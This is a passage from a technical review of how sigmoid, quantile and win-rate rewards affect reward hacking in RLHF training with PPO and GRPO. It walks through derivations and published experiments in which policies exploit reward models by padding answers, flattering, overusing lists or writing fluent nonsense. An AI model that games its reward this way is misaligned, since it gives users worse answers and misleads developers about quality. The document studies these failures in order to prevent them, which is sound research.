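Dropping the division isn't quite enough to restore the limit. The derivation uses KL(π ‖ π_ref) as its penalty, but the paper shows that the gradient of GRPO's standard penalty matches that of KL(π_ref ‖ π). This penalty is large when the policy stops producing the starting policy's responses, but small when it starts producing new ones. Moving 90% of the probability to an exploit adds about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the penalty, whether the exploit was originally one response in a thousand or one in a billion.

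Suppose the exploit receives a sigmoid reward of 1 and every other answer receives 0.5, with β = 0.1 and no division by the group's standard deviation. Under the ordinary KL penalty, an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million ends at about 0.015%. Under GRPO's penalty and with large groups, it ends at 80% or more by the paper's condition for a stable policy. Subtracting the penalty inside the reward, as Fu and colleagues do in PPO, restores the ordinary KL divergence and the 1/β limit.

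These formulas describe where training ends, but an update can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it at least once. A response with a starting probability of one in 10^40 will never be sampled, so the formulas matter for exploits that are uncommon but likely enough to be sampled during training.

Ranks and win rates work better than sigmoids here. Without ties, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies win rates by a constant, about 3.5 in a large group. A β of 0.1 then acts like 0.029, no matter how high the scores get.

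### The case for a ceiling

The strongest theoretical argument for bounding a reward is that it prevents a failure of the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models with heavy-tailed scores, meaning that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that a policy can then reach any average score, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

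A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the starting policy by occasionally writing responses with extremely high scores. Suppose the chance that a starting response scores above t is 1/t². Scores above a million then occur once in 10^12 responses. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 responses raises its average score by at least 100, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of less than 0.002 nats. The other 9,999 responses are as good as before, so real quality hardly changes. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats, so the KL penalty would discourage it.

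Applying a sigmoid to each response's score caps its reward at 1, so rare responses can't raise the average reward much. Responses that occur once in 10,000 can add at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer applied the sigmoid to the policy's average score instead, the near-optimal policies would be no better than the starting one in real quality.

They also tested whether reward models have heavy tails. They scored random strings of tokens with two open reward models, and text from a language model with one of them. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for strings that would score as high as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the language model's ordinary text. It was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score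 by only 0.02. A ceiling therefore guards against a failure that these reward models didn't seem to have, though others might.

Light-tailed errors alone don't make a reward model safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that real quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but only if the reward model's errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. They think real errors depend on quality, and bounding the reward doesn't remove that dependence.

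The other argument for a ceiling is that it shifts training away from prompts where responses already score far above the reference. A policy uses the same weights for every prompt and has a limited number of updates, so improving on one prompt can come at the expense of another. With a sigmoid, raising a response's score from 0 to 1 above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, about 55 times the 0.004 added by raising it from 5 to 6.

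Wang and colleagues make this case for their log-sigmoid, using the earlier pair of responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by 10 under raw scores and by 1.01 under the log-sigmoid. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the factors are about ten billion and 1.1.

This seems the more practical of the two arguments because it doesn't depend on extraordinary scores. But a sigmoid also directs effort toward hard prompts where the policy hasn't yet beaten the reference, and on those an exploit may be the easiest way to win.

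### Fixed opponents and moving opponents

The sigmoid's incentive fades because the reference response never improves. The incentive from ranks and win rates can fade for the same reason if the responses used for comparison stay fixed. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) defines a response's reward as the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response at the 90th percentile gets a reward of 0.9, whatever the reward model's scale.

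The quantile rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalizing constant Z, which is usually impossible to compute, equals β(e^(1/β) − 1). Matrenok and colleagues can therefore calculate how much more or less likely a response is under the optimal policy than under the starting model. They train the policy to match this value by regression, without groups or pairs of responses.

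The optimum is close to picking the best of N responses from the starting model, where N = 1/β + 1. This is the best of 11 at β = 0.1 and the best of 201 at β = 0.005. According to the formula for π*, the policy moves about ln(1/β) − 1 nats from the starting model, far below the general limit of 1/β. By definition, only 1% of the starting model's responses can be in its top 1%, and those just below the top get almost as much reward, so concentrating probability on a few extreme responses would add little reward.

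A within-group win rate ranks each response against the current policy instead, so the opponents improve as the policy does. We can solve for the end point if nobody divides by the standard deviation, there are no ties, and an ordinary KL penalty ties the policy to the starting model. Let F(u) be the share of the final policy's responses that rank below the starting model's quantile u. At the optimum the slope of F is proportional to exp(F(u)/β), which gives

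F(u) = −β ln(1 − u(1 − e^(−1/β))).

Suppose the top 1% of the starting model's responses, as the reward model ranks them, are all exploits.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits' final share, fixed opponents | 9.5% | 86% |
| Exploits' final share, current policy as opponent | 54% | 98% |
| KL divergence, fixed opponents | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence, current policy as opponent | 2.7 | 95 |

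The order of the responses and the penalty are the same in every row. At β = 0.1, letting the opponents improve is enough to raise the share of exploits from a tenth of the responses to more than half. This is also why two methods that both "train on ranks" can produce very different policies.

Matrenok and colleagues estimated the quantiles from 1 to 20 starting responses per prompt. With only one starting response, the reward is 1 for any response that scores at least as high and 0 otherwise, so the incentive to score higher ends even sooner. Their closest comparison with raw scores is REBEL, which trains on score differences between pairs of responses. On the length-adjusted AlpacaEval benchmark, a Llama model trained with quantile rewards had a win rate of 50.6%, compared with 46.3% for REBEL, with one dataset, and 49.8% compared with 39.5% with another. The two methods differ in more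 than the transform, so the quantiles may not explain the whole difference. Both methods avoided a strong tendency toward longer answers, and ranking can't be the reason, since REBEL uses raw score differences.

Drawing opponents from the current policy has an advantage over using a fixed mix when a judge's preferences don't come from scores. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 51% of the time and A to C 51% of the time, but prefers B to C 99% of the time. A beats both, yet against an even mix of all three, B has the higher average win rate, 66% to A's 51%. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for any fixed mix of opponents, some set of preferences causes this kind of failure. When opponents come from the current policy, A's average win rate overtakes B's once C falls below about 2% of the responses. This failure never occurs when win rates come from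 Bradley–Terry scores.

A KL penalty gives lasting protection only if its reference policy stays fixed. Chen and colleagues also study Identity Preference Optimization, which trains in rounds on pairwise preferences. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and uses it as the reference, the limit resets, and the odds can grow by another factor of e^(1/β) every round. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy collapses onto the top-ranked response if the opposing responses also come from the current policy and the preferences follow a consistent ranking of the Bradley–Terry kind.

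### GRPO as a tournament

Ordinary GRPO with groups of two trains on win rates, even when given raw scores, because dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* shows that a response's expected advantage is then the probability that it beats a new response from the current policy, minus the probability that it loses. Up to constants, this is the objective of Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a policy that no other policy can beat in pairwise comparisons.

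Where training ends up depends on how consistently the exploit wins, not on how much it wins by. If a reward model always scores an exploit a hundredth of a point above the only alternative, the exploit ends with at least 90% of the probability at β = 0.1. If a noisy judge picks the exploit only 60% of the time, that guaranteed minimum falls to 50%.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the link between GRPO and pairwise training to larger groups, for rewards of 0 or 1. If m of the K responses succeed and n fail, the GRPO update is √(mn)/K times an average over all pairs of one success and one failure. Each pair pushes the policy to make the success more likely and the failure less likely. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, combines the same pushes with different positive weights. The two methods may reach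 different policies because the weights determine where the pushes balance.

Gao and colleagues prove a more general result for GRPO without the division. It covers any reward that depends on the whole group and treats a response's group-mates alike. The expected update follows

(the response's own expected reward) − 1/(K − 1) × (its effect on its group-mates' total reward).

For an ordinary reward, the second term is a constant and drops out. When rewards depend on the group, GRPO favors a response that lowers its group-mates' rewards. In effect, GRPO scores each response by its own reward minus the average reward of the others, and these differences sum to zero across the group.

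The theorem predicts the results of training well. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with rewards for giving diverse answers, and in all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from that prediction by at most 0.018 in total. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for matching the spread of public opinion on survey questions. With groups of two, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. The theorem also applies to a judge's win rates, but they didn't test those in this way.

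When responses are rewarded by their win rates against the rest of their group, the group's average reward is fixed, so the training signal comes entirely from competition between responses. Gao and colleagues propose a corrected method, Team-GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward. If win rates were the only reward, Team-GRPO would give every response an advantage of zero, because no response can change the group's total.

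They also prove that an update based on such comparisons is generally not the gradient of any function of the policy, so there is no quantity that training steadily increases. This is often less serious than it sounds. If a judge always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the update is still not a gradient, but training moves toward A because A has an expected win rate above one half in any mix with the others. The problem is more serious when no response is preferred to all the others.

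### Three responses and a cyclic judge

Suppose a judge always prefers a padded answer (A) to a concise one (B), the concise one to a flattering one (C), and the flattering one to the padded one. Let a, b and c be their shares of the current policy's responses. Against a random group-mate, counting a tie as half a win, the padded answer's expected win rate is a/2 + b. Subtracting the group average of one half gives the expected advantages:

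A: (b − c)/2, B: (c − a)/2, C: (a − b)/2.

| Current mix of A, B and C | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

Flattery gains when padding is common, concise answers gain when flattery is common, and padding gains again when concise answers are common. No objective can rise at every stage of this cycle, because it would have to rank flattery above padding, concise answers above flattery, and padding above concise answers. The logged reward stays flat throughout, and a developer who stops the run gets whichever type of answer is ahead at the time.

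A KL penalty can stop the circling. If the starting policy writes the three answers equally often, small updates with a penalty toward that policy spiral in to an equal mix. Padding and flattery then permanently make up two thirds of the responses, even though each loses to another answer. Without the penalty, nothing pulls the policy back toward the equal mix.

Large updates can keep the policy cycling despite the penalty. In Chen and colleagues' model, each round finds the optimum against the previous round's policy. With a fixed reference policy and a judge that prefers each winner 90% of the time, the equal mix is unstable under their condition for any penalty weight below 0.23. If the judge prefers each winner 60% of the time, the threshold is about 0.058. If the reference moves with the policy, the equal mix is always unstable.

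Chen and colleagues also ran this model on preferences derived from human ratings of real responses, using 118 cyclic sets of four responses. Many of the sets produced oscillations, which grew on average with larger updates and with a reference that tracked the policy more closely. But the researchers chose a quality such as helpfulness or correctness at random for each pair, which produces cycles that a judge with one steady standard might not. They also iterated the formula instead of training a language model, so how often real judges make a policy oscillate still has to be measured. One of the remedies they suggest is to draw some of the opponents from a frozen policy, which also restores some of the saturation that fixed opponents provide.

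## Experiments with sigmoid and other bounded rewards

The derivations suggest that a bounded reward should help most under PPO, where the KL penalty is part of the reward. It should help less under ordinary GRPO, where dividing by the group's standard deviation removes most of the ceiling's effect. Published experiments fit that pattern so far, but they don't establish the reason for it, because the PPO and GRPO runs differ in several ways. The clearest benefit under GRPO also comes from one run of one model.

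### Clipping and the log-sigmoid

The simplest bounded reward is a clipped score. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained the open chat model Vicuna-7B on scores clipped to the range from −c to c, where c is a constant the developer chooses. They tried many settings and plotted GPT-4's preference for each policy's responses against the responses' average length, since policies that exploit a reward model tend to write longer answers. Among policies that wrote about as much as the starting model, a well-chosen c gave better responses than no clipping. A tight limit of c = 1 could hold back learning, because the policy gained nothing by scoring above 1.

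Clipping rewards helped under both PPO and ReMax, which has no critic. ReMax subtracts the reward of the policy's greedily decoded response from each response's reward, but doesn't divide by a standard deviation. A cap can therefore help without a critic, at least when nothing rescales the rewards afterward.

A fixed clipping threshold c is the same for every prompt, although a score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. *ODIN* concludes that clipping needs careful tuning, and proposes a reward model with separate outputs for length and content, using only the content output in RL training.

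Wang and colleagues avoid a fixed limit by centering each score on a reference before applying the log-sigmoid. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using two 220-million-parameter reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For each reward, they ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty so they could compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. At every distance, the log-sigmoid policies won more often than the raw-score policies, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones and may share their flaws, so the judge is more independent.

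Wang and colleagues also counted how often policies did two things that their reward models overrated: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Policies trained on raw scores learned to do both, much more than policies trained on the log-sigmoid. Centering alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid without centering did worse than raw scores.

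Their transform also helps when a developer adds two rewards together. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The two responses have the same total raw score. After the log-sigmoid, the balanced response has the higher total, and with a penalty weight of 1 the optimal policy multiplies its odds by 1.8. A transform can therefore preserve the order of responses on each score but change their order on the sum. Wang and colleagues credit this effect for most of the improvement in policies that had stayed close to the starting model, since those policies had little exploitation to prevent.

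### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments on a bounded reward. Their method, Preference as Reward, compares each response with M reference responses from the starting model:

reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r(y) − r(y_m)), summed over m = 1, …, M.

This is the reward model's estimate of how often y would beat a typical response from the starting model. With a single reference, the score at which the reward levels off depends on which response happens to be sampled. If two references score 0 and 4, a response that improves from 3 to 5 gains 0.04 against the first alone, 0.46 against the second alone and 0.25 when the two are averaged. Fu and colleagues use ten references by default, but a run with only one went much the same way, so the differences between references seem to average out over many prompts. A sigmoid of the raw score with no reference did much worse.

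Fu and colleagues designed the reward on the principles that it should be bounded and that it should rise quickly at first, then level off gradually. To test the second principle, they compared several S-shaped curves. One was σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centered score. This curve is nearly flat at z = 0, where training begins, and climbs from 0.05 to 0.95 as z goes from 2 to 4. The policy learned slowly at first and later exploited the reward model. Since this curve has the same floor and ceiling as the ordinary sigmoid, a bound alone doesn't prevent exploitation.

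The case for the first principle includes a theorem about the critic, which learns to predict the return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ for every token of delay. If every reward is smaller than 1 in magnitude, the return is at most 1/(1 − γ) in magnitude and its variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)². Fu and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so the variance bound is a million, which is far too loose to explain a steadier critic.

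The sigmoid reward is given only at the last token, so the return lies between 0 and 1 if we leave out the KL penalties. This gives a much tighter variance bound of 1/4, whereas raw scores have no such limit.

In the PPO runs, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with the sigmoid, but part of this difference comes from the smaller scale of the targets. The loss is a squared error, so making every target ten times smaller makes the loss a hundred times smaller even if the critic predicts no better. The fraction of the variance in returns that the critic explains would be a fairer measure.

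### The PPO comparison

Fu and colleagues first tested the sigmoid with PPO on Google's open model Gemma2-2B. They trained on about 33,000 examples from the preference dataset UltraFeedback Binarized, with a reward model that matched about 70% of the held-out preference labels. They compared the sigmoid with raw scores and seven other methods, four that transform the score and three that change the reward model. After one pass through the data, they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval, using length-adjusted win rates, and to score each policy from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation benchmark.

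| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardized with running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one deviation around running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |
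| Five reward models with averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Reward model from *ODIN* | 0.0% | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Reward model with a penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 1.45 | 1,868 |

When trained on raw scores, the policy lost nearly every comparison with its starting model. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, a raw-score policy wrote of "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". The table therefore mostly shows which policies broke down. It is less informative about subtler exploitation, such as padding answers while staying fluent.

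The clipped scores failed although they had a ceiling at every moment. That ceiling was one standard deviation above the running mean, so it rose with the policy's scores, and the policy could always gain by scoring higher. The sigmoid's ceiling instead depends on a fixed set of responses from the starting model.

Minmax came within four points of the sigmoid. It subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range between the lowest and highest, which leaves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores unchanged. If scores have ranged over 10 units, each unit adds 0.1 to the reward, and the KL penalty weight of 0.005 acts like a weight of 0.05 on raw scores. Fu and colleagues also got better responses from raw scores by raising that weight to 0.1, so much of the sigmoid's advantage over raw scores may come from making the reward smaller relative to the penalty. Smaller rewards are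 also easier for a critic to predict, so we can't tell from the Minmax result which effect matters more.

The log-sigmoid's poor result is surprising, given that Wang and colleagues found an improvement at every KL level. The penalty weight may explain some of the difference. Fu and colleagues set the log-sigmoid's reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so most early responses fell below it, where the curve's slope is between 0.5 and 1. The ordinary sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Early in training, each point of score therefore changed the log-sigmoid reward at least twice as much for the same penalty weight, and a heavier penalty might have suited it better.

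Fu and colleagues then trained the three best methods for a second pass through the data. The win rates of Minmax and WARM fell, while the sigmoid's stayed high. This is better evidence than the first pass that the sigmoid's shape helps, because the reward under Minmax keeps rising with every additional point, while the sigmoid's rises by less and less. Fu and colleagues say the sigmoid delays exploitation, which is a reasonable claim given two passes on one model.

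### Where the scores stop tracking quality

If the reward model were well calibrated, a response with a preference score of 0.7 would beat the reference 70% of the time. Fu and colleagues compared the preference scores with win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3. The scores tracked the win rates up to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that. They take this as a reason to bound the reward.

For a single response and reference, a preference score of 0.8 means the response scores only 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid's slope there is still 64% of its maximum, and it doesn't fall below 10% until the lead reaches about 3.6 points. The sigmoid therefore keeps rewarding higher scores well after the reward model has stopped being reliable. A curve that leveled off sooner might do better, and Fu and colleagues list how quickly the reward should saturate as an open question.

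Most of these results rely on language models as judges. As a check, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses by hand. Each pair had one response from a Gemma2-2B policy trained with PPO and the sigmoid, and one reference response. One researcher preferred the policy's response in 70.0% of the pairs and the other in 71.5%, while the judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred it in 68.5%. The two researchers agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs, and GPT-5-nano agreed with each of them almost as often, on about 75%.

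This check supports using GPT-5-nano to judge ordinary responses. It doesn't compare the sigmoid with raw scores, because all the policy responses came from sigmoid training. It also includes little output from policies that have learned to exploit a reward model, which is where a judge most needs checking.

### GRPO, model by model

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared raw scores with the sigmoid on four models and several algorithms. They used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with human preference labels. They had GPT-5-nano compare each policy's answers with the starting model's on 256 test prompts. For GRPO, they sampled five responses per prompt and divided by the group's standard deviation. These runs were short, covering a tenth or a fifth of roughly 43,000 training examples.

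| Model | Prompts seen | Learning rate | Raw scores | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 8,600 | 2 × 10^−6 | Stable, slight divergence late | Much the same |
| Gemma2-9B | 4,300 | 3 × 10^−7 | Win rate slips late | Much the same |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4,300 | 2 × 10^−6 | Win rate falls from 0.68 to 0.52 | Win rate ends near 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4,300 | 4 × 10^−6 | Win rate ends near 0.84 | Win rate ends near 0.81 |

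On Gemma2-2B, both policies stayed stable, and the proxy reward and the win rate diverged only slightly near the end. But the GRPO run may have been too short to show a difference. Under PPO, the same model's win rate with raw scores began to fall only after about 10,000 prompts, more than the GRPO run covered. The GRPO run used a learning rate more than three times as high, so the prompt counts aren't directly comparable.

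Gemma2-9B, which had the lowest learning rate of the four, showed mild exploitation with both rewards. Over roughly the last 800 prompts, the proxy rewards rose while the win rates declined. The sigmoid made no clear difference.

Llama3.1-8B was the only case of sustained exploitation under GRPO. From about 1,700 prompts onward, the raw-score policy's proxy reward kept rising while its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, barely better than the starting model. The sigmoid policy's proxy reward also kept rising as its win rate declined, but its win rate ended near 0.62. The sigmoid reduced the damage but did not prevent exploitation. Stopping the raw-score run at about 1,700 prompts would have given a better policy than either run's final one.

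On Qwen3-4B-Base, both policies improved throughout, and the one trained on raw scores finished slightly ahead. The model didn't collapse under PPO either. Fu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning makes it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

With 256 test prompts, the random choice of prompts alone can easily change the difference between two win rates by 3 or 4 percentage points. The three-point gap on Qwen is therefore too small to count as evidence against the sigmoid. The ten-point gap on Llama is probably larger than this noise, but training again with a different random seed could still give a different result.

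Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has little effect on peak performance, meaning the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers can choose the stopping point less precisely. This benefit is much smaller for a developer who can evaluate ten checkpoints and keep the best one than for one who can't run frequent outside evaluations.

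Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no reward model, also performed well. Its final win rate was about 0.74 on Llama, well above both GRPO policies, and it had the best final win rate on Gemma2-9B. On Qwen it reached about 0.77, but GRPO did better with either reward. On all four models, the sigmoid either made little difference under GRPO or produced a policy that did worse than a simpler method.

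### Does a steadier critic explain the gains?

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to a steadier critic, and GRPO has no critic. Their results with PPO and with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic, lend this some support. The raw-score runs collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama under PPO, and on both Gemma2 models under A2C. The sigmoid prevented all four collapses, and none of the GRPO runs collapsed.

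However, a collapse differs from exploitation, in which the proxy reward rises while the win rate falls. On Gemma2-2B under A2C, the raw-score policy first exploited the reward model and then collapsed. Its proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell. Then its proxy reward dropped to about 1.7 and its win rate to 0.40, while the sigmoid policy held a win rate near 0.74. An unstable critic is a plausible cause of the collapse, but the exploitation could happen even with a perfect critic, because such a critic would still predict the reward model's scores, including their errors.

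The results on Llama fit the critic explanation least well. Under A2C, which has a critic, neither raw scores nor the sigmoid led to clear exploitation. Raw scores did lead to sustained exploitation under GRPO, which has no critic, and the sigmoid reduced it. ReMax has no critic either, so the improvement from clipping in *ODIN* can't have come from one.

The PPO and GRPO runs also differ in how they apply the KL penalty and normalization, which could matter as much. In PPO, Fu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward and then normalize the advantages over the whole batch. The sigmoid makes the reward smaller relative to the penalty, and the normalization preserves that change because it rescales both together. In GRPO, they normalize the rewards within each group before applying the penalty separately, so a smaller reward doesn't make the penalty matter more. We would therefore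 expect the sigmoid to have a larger effect under PPO even if both algorithms estimated the advantage perfectly.

A sigmoid could still help Llama under GRPO by bringing an outlier closer to the other scores when a group's scores are widely spread. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of 1.66 and the useful one −0.15.

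The other two scores must add up to 8, and values of 5.4 and 2.6 reproduce the published advantages. We can use these values to work out what a sigmoid would do.

| Training reward | Long answer (20) | Useful answer (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.66 | −0.15 |
| Sigmoid, reference scores 8 | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| Sigmoid, reference scores 2 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

In both cases the order of the responses stays the same, but the group's mean reward falls below the useful answer's. The useful answer's advantage therefore becomes positive, and the update makes it more likely instead of less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploitation often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which would make this change of sign a benefit. With the lower reference, the sigmoid also removes almost all of the long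 answer's lead. However, it never gives the long answer a negative advantage, which fits the partial protection on Llama.

### Independent tests under GRPO

In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) use Preference as Reward as one of the baselines for their own method. The method uses the policy's internal representations of higher- and lower-scoring responses to find responses that pull in an unusual direction, and replaces them with others from the same group. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters using GRPO, including the division by the group's standard deviation. For dialogue, the reward model ArmoRM provided the scores and the language model Qwen-MAX did the evaluation. For mathematics, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

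| Method | Dialogue, 1.7B | Dialogue, 4B | Math, 1.7B | Math, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.835 | 0.867 | 39.8% | 54.8% |
| GRPO with sigmoid | 0.849 | 0.876 | 39.3% | 55.0% |
| GEOALIGN | 0.889 | 0.889 | 40.4% | 55.9% |

The sigmoid's gains on dialogue are small and may only reflect variation between runs. The mathematics runs give a rough measure of that variation. Their rewards take only two values, so applying a sigmoid and then dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as plain GRPO, apart from the small constant in the denominator. The two methods should therefore perform equally well, but they differ by half a point on one model and by 0.2 points in the opposite direction on the other.

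The sigmoid may have had almost no effect in the dialogue runs either. ArmoRM gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses an average score of about 0.05 before reinforcement learning and about 0.084 after. For score differences below 0.1, the sigmoid is within a tenth of a percent of a straight line, and GRPO's normalization cancels any linear rescaling. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores before applying the sigmoid, which they don't mention doing, their dialogue runs also compared two nearly identical algorithms.

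Some of Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the sigmoid reward helps. In direct comparisons on the larger model, the sigmoid policy lost to the GEOALIGN policy by 8 percentage points (wins minus losses), while the plain GRPO policy lost to it by 18. On the smaller model, the margins were 48 and 58 points. But each baseline policy came from a single full run. Zhou and colleagues repeated only plain GRPO and their own method with different seeds, and only for the first 100 steps.

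The sigmoid also had little exploitation to prevent. Plain GRPO raised the judge's score for the smaller model from 0.43 to 0.84 while the proxy reward rose too. Fu and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-4B-Base were stable as well, so Qwen models are a weak test of any defense against exploitation, at least over runs of this length.

Zhou and colleagues also corrupted some of the dialogue rewards on purpose. For a share of the responses, they replaced rewards below the group mean with the group's highest reward and rewards above the mean with its lowest. They then measured the clean ArmoRM score of the resulting policy.

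| Share of rewards corrupted | Plain GRPO | GRPO with sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0839 | 0.0841 |
| 5% | 0.0826 | 0.0824 |
| 10% | 0.0808 | 0.0814 |

The sigmoid gave no consistent protection, which is unsurprising because the corruption reverses the order of the responses and the sigmoid keeps the reversed order. Real exploits resemble this corruption when the reward model ranks a bad response first.

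Bounding a reward does not limit how strongly it can steer a GRPO update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports on language-model agents that received a small, bounded bonus for their predictions in addition to the main reward. When the bonus accounted for most of the reward differences within a group, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation produced advantages of 5 to 9 in magnitude. The agents collapsed into behavior that was optimal for the prediction bonus, while the comparison runs never collapsed.

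### The missing runs

None of these studies compares raw scores with a sigmoid under GRPO without the standard-deviation division, but there is good reason to expect that removing the division would change the result. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes KAPPO, a method that scales rewards differently for each prompt. The paper shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this scaling, while subtracting only the group's mean preserves it. The cancellation is incomplete with a learned reward model, whose scores are more varied, but the effect of a sigmoid's ceiling depends on the same kind of scaling between prompts.

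Fu and colleagues also don't report repeating their training runs with different seeds, and unlike Wang and colleagues, they don't compare policies at matched KL divergence. On Llama, the sigmoid policy may have ended with a higher win rate because it stayed closer to the starting model. If so, a heavier KL penalty, a lower learning rate or stopping earlier might have produced an equally high win rate.

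Llama3.1-8B would suit a direct test because it is the one model on which GRPO clearly exploited the reward model. A team could train it with raw scores and with the sigmoid, each with and without the division. If the division weakens the sigmoid, removing it should widen the ten-point gap between the two rewards. If the sigmoid mainly helps by steadying a critic, the gap should stay about the same, because neither version of GRPO has a critic. The team would need to run several seeds. It would also need to try several KL penalty weights for each version, because removing the division changes the balance between reward and penalty.

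Ono and colleagues already have most of the setup needed to test a sigmoid reward. They train with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and measure quality with a separate gold reward model. Their own method gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model. They compare it with plain Dr. GRPO and three other defenses against reward hacking. They don't list a sigmoid reward among these methods, but adding one would take little work.

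## Experiments that replace the same scores with ranks or win rates

If exploitation comes mainly from a few greatly inflated scores, training on ranks should limit it. But the derivations give little reason to expect this to stop the raw score from rising.

Ranking rewards predates RLHF. Evolution strategies improve a solution by scoring batches of random variations on it, and *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) replaced those scores with ranks so that no order-preserving change to the scores could affect the search. For group-based RLHF, the main evidence comes from two papers, *GOPO* on text and *Pref-GRPO* on images.

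### GOPO on three text tasks

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using either ordinary GRPO or GOPO's evenly spaced advantages. The tasks were summarizing posts from the TL;DR dataset, chatting on UltraChat prompts, and following instructions. Each step used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt, so the eight GOPO advantages were ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29. An open reward model, usually Skywork, scored the responses for both methods.

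On the tasks and model sizes that Choi and colleagues plot, the average reward-model score stayed higher under GOPO, which uses ranks, than under GRPO throughout training, on both training and validation prompts. GOPO reached GRPO's final validation score in roughly half the steps. These curves suggest that ranking does not reduce optimization pressure on the proxy reward.

GPT-5, acting as an outside judge, compared GOPO's responses with GRPO's on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The two responses were shown in random order, and the one that won on most of the criteria won the comparison. Choi and colleagues report win rates for 168 combinations of model, task (chat or summarization), checkpoint and sampling temperature (how random the policy's word choices are), always with the two policies at the same point in training. Of these win rates, 144 lie between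 0.50 and 0.60, and the full range is 0.46 to 0.62.

Choi and colleagues conclude that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win wherever training stops. That is too strong, since 22 of the 168 win rates are below one half, though many of those are probably noise. GOPO's average win rate is 0.57 on summarization with the largest model, which is a real lead, but 0.51 on chat with the smallest, which is close to no lead. The confidence intervals come from generating responses with several random seeds, so they don't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

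### Equal steps and equal scores

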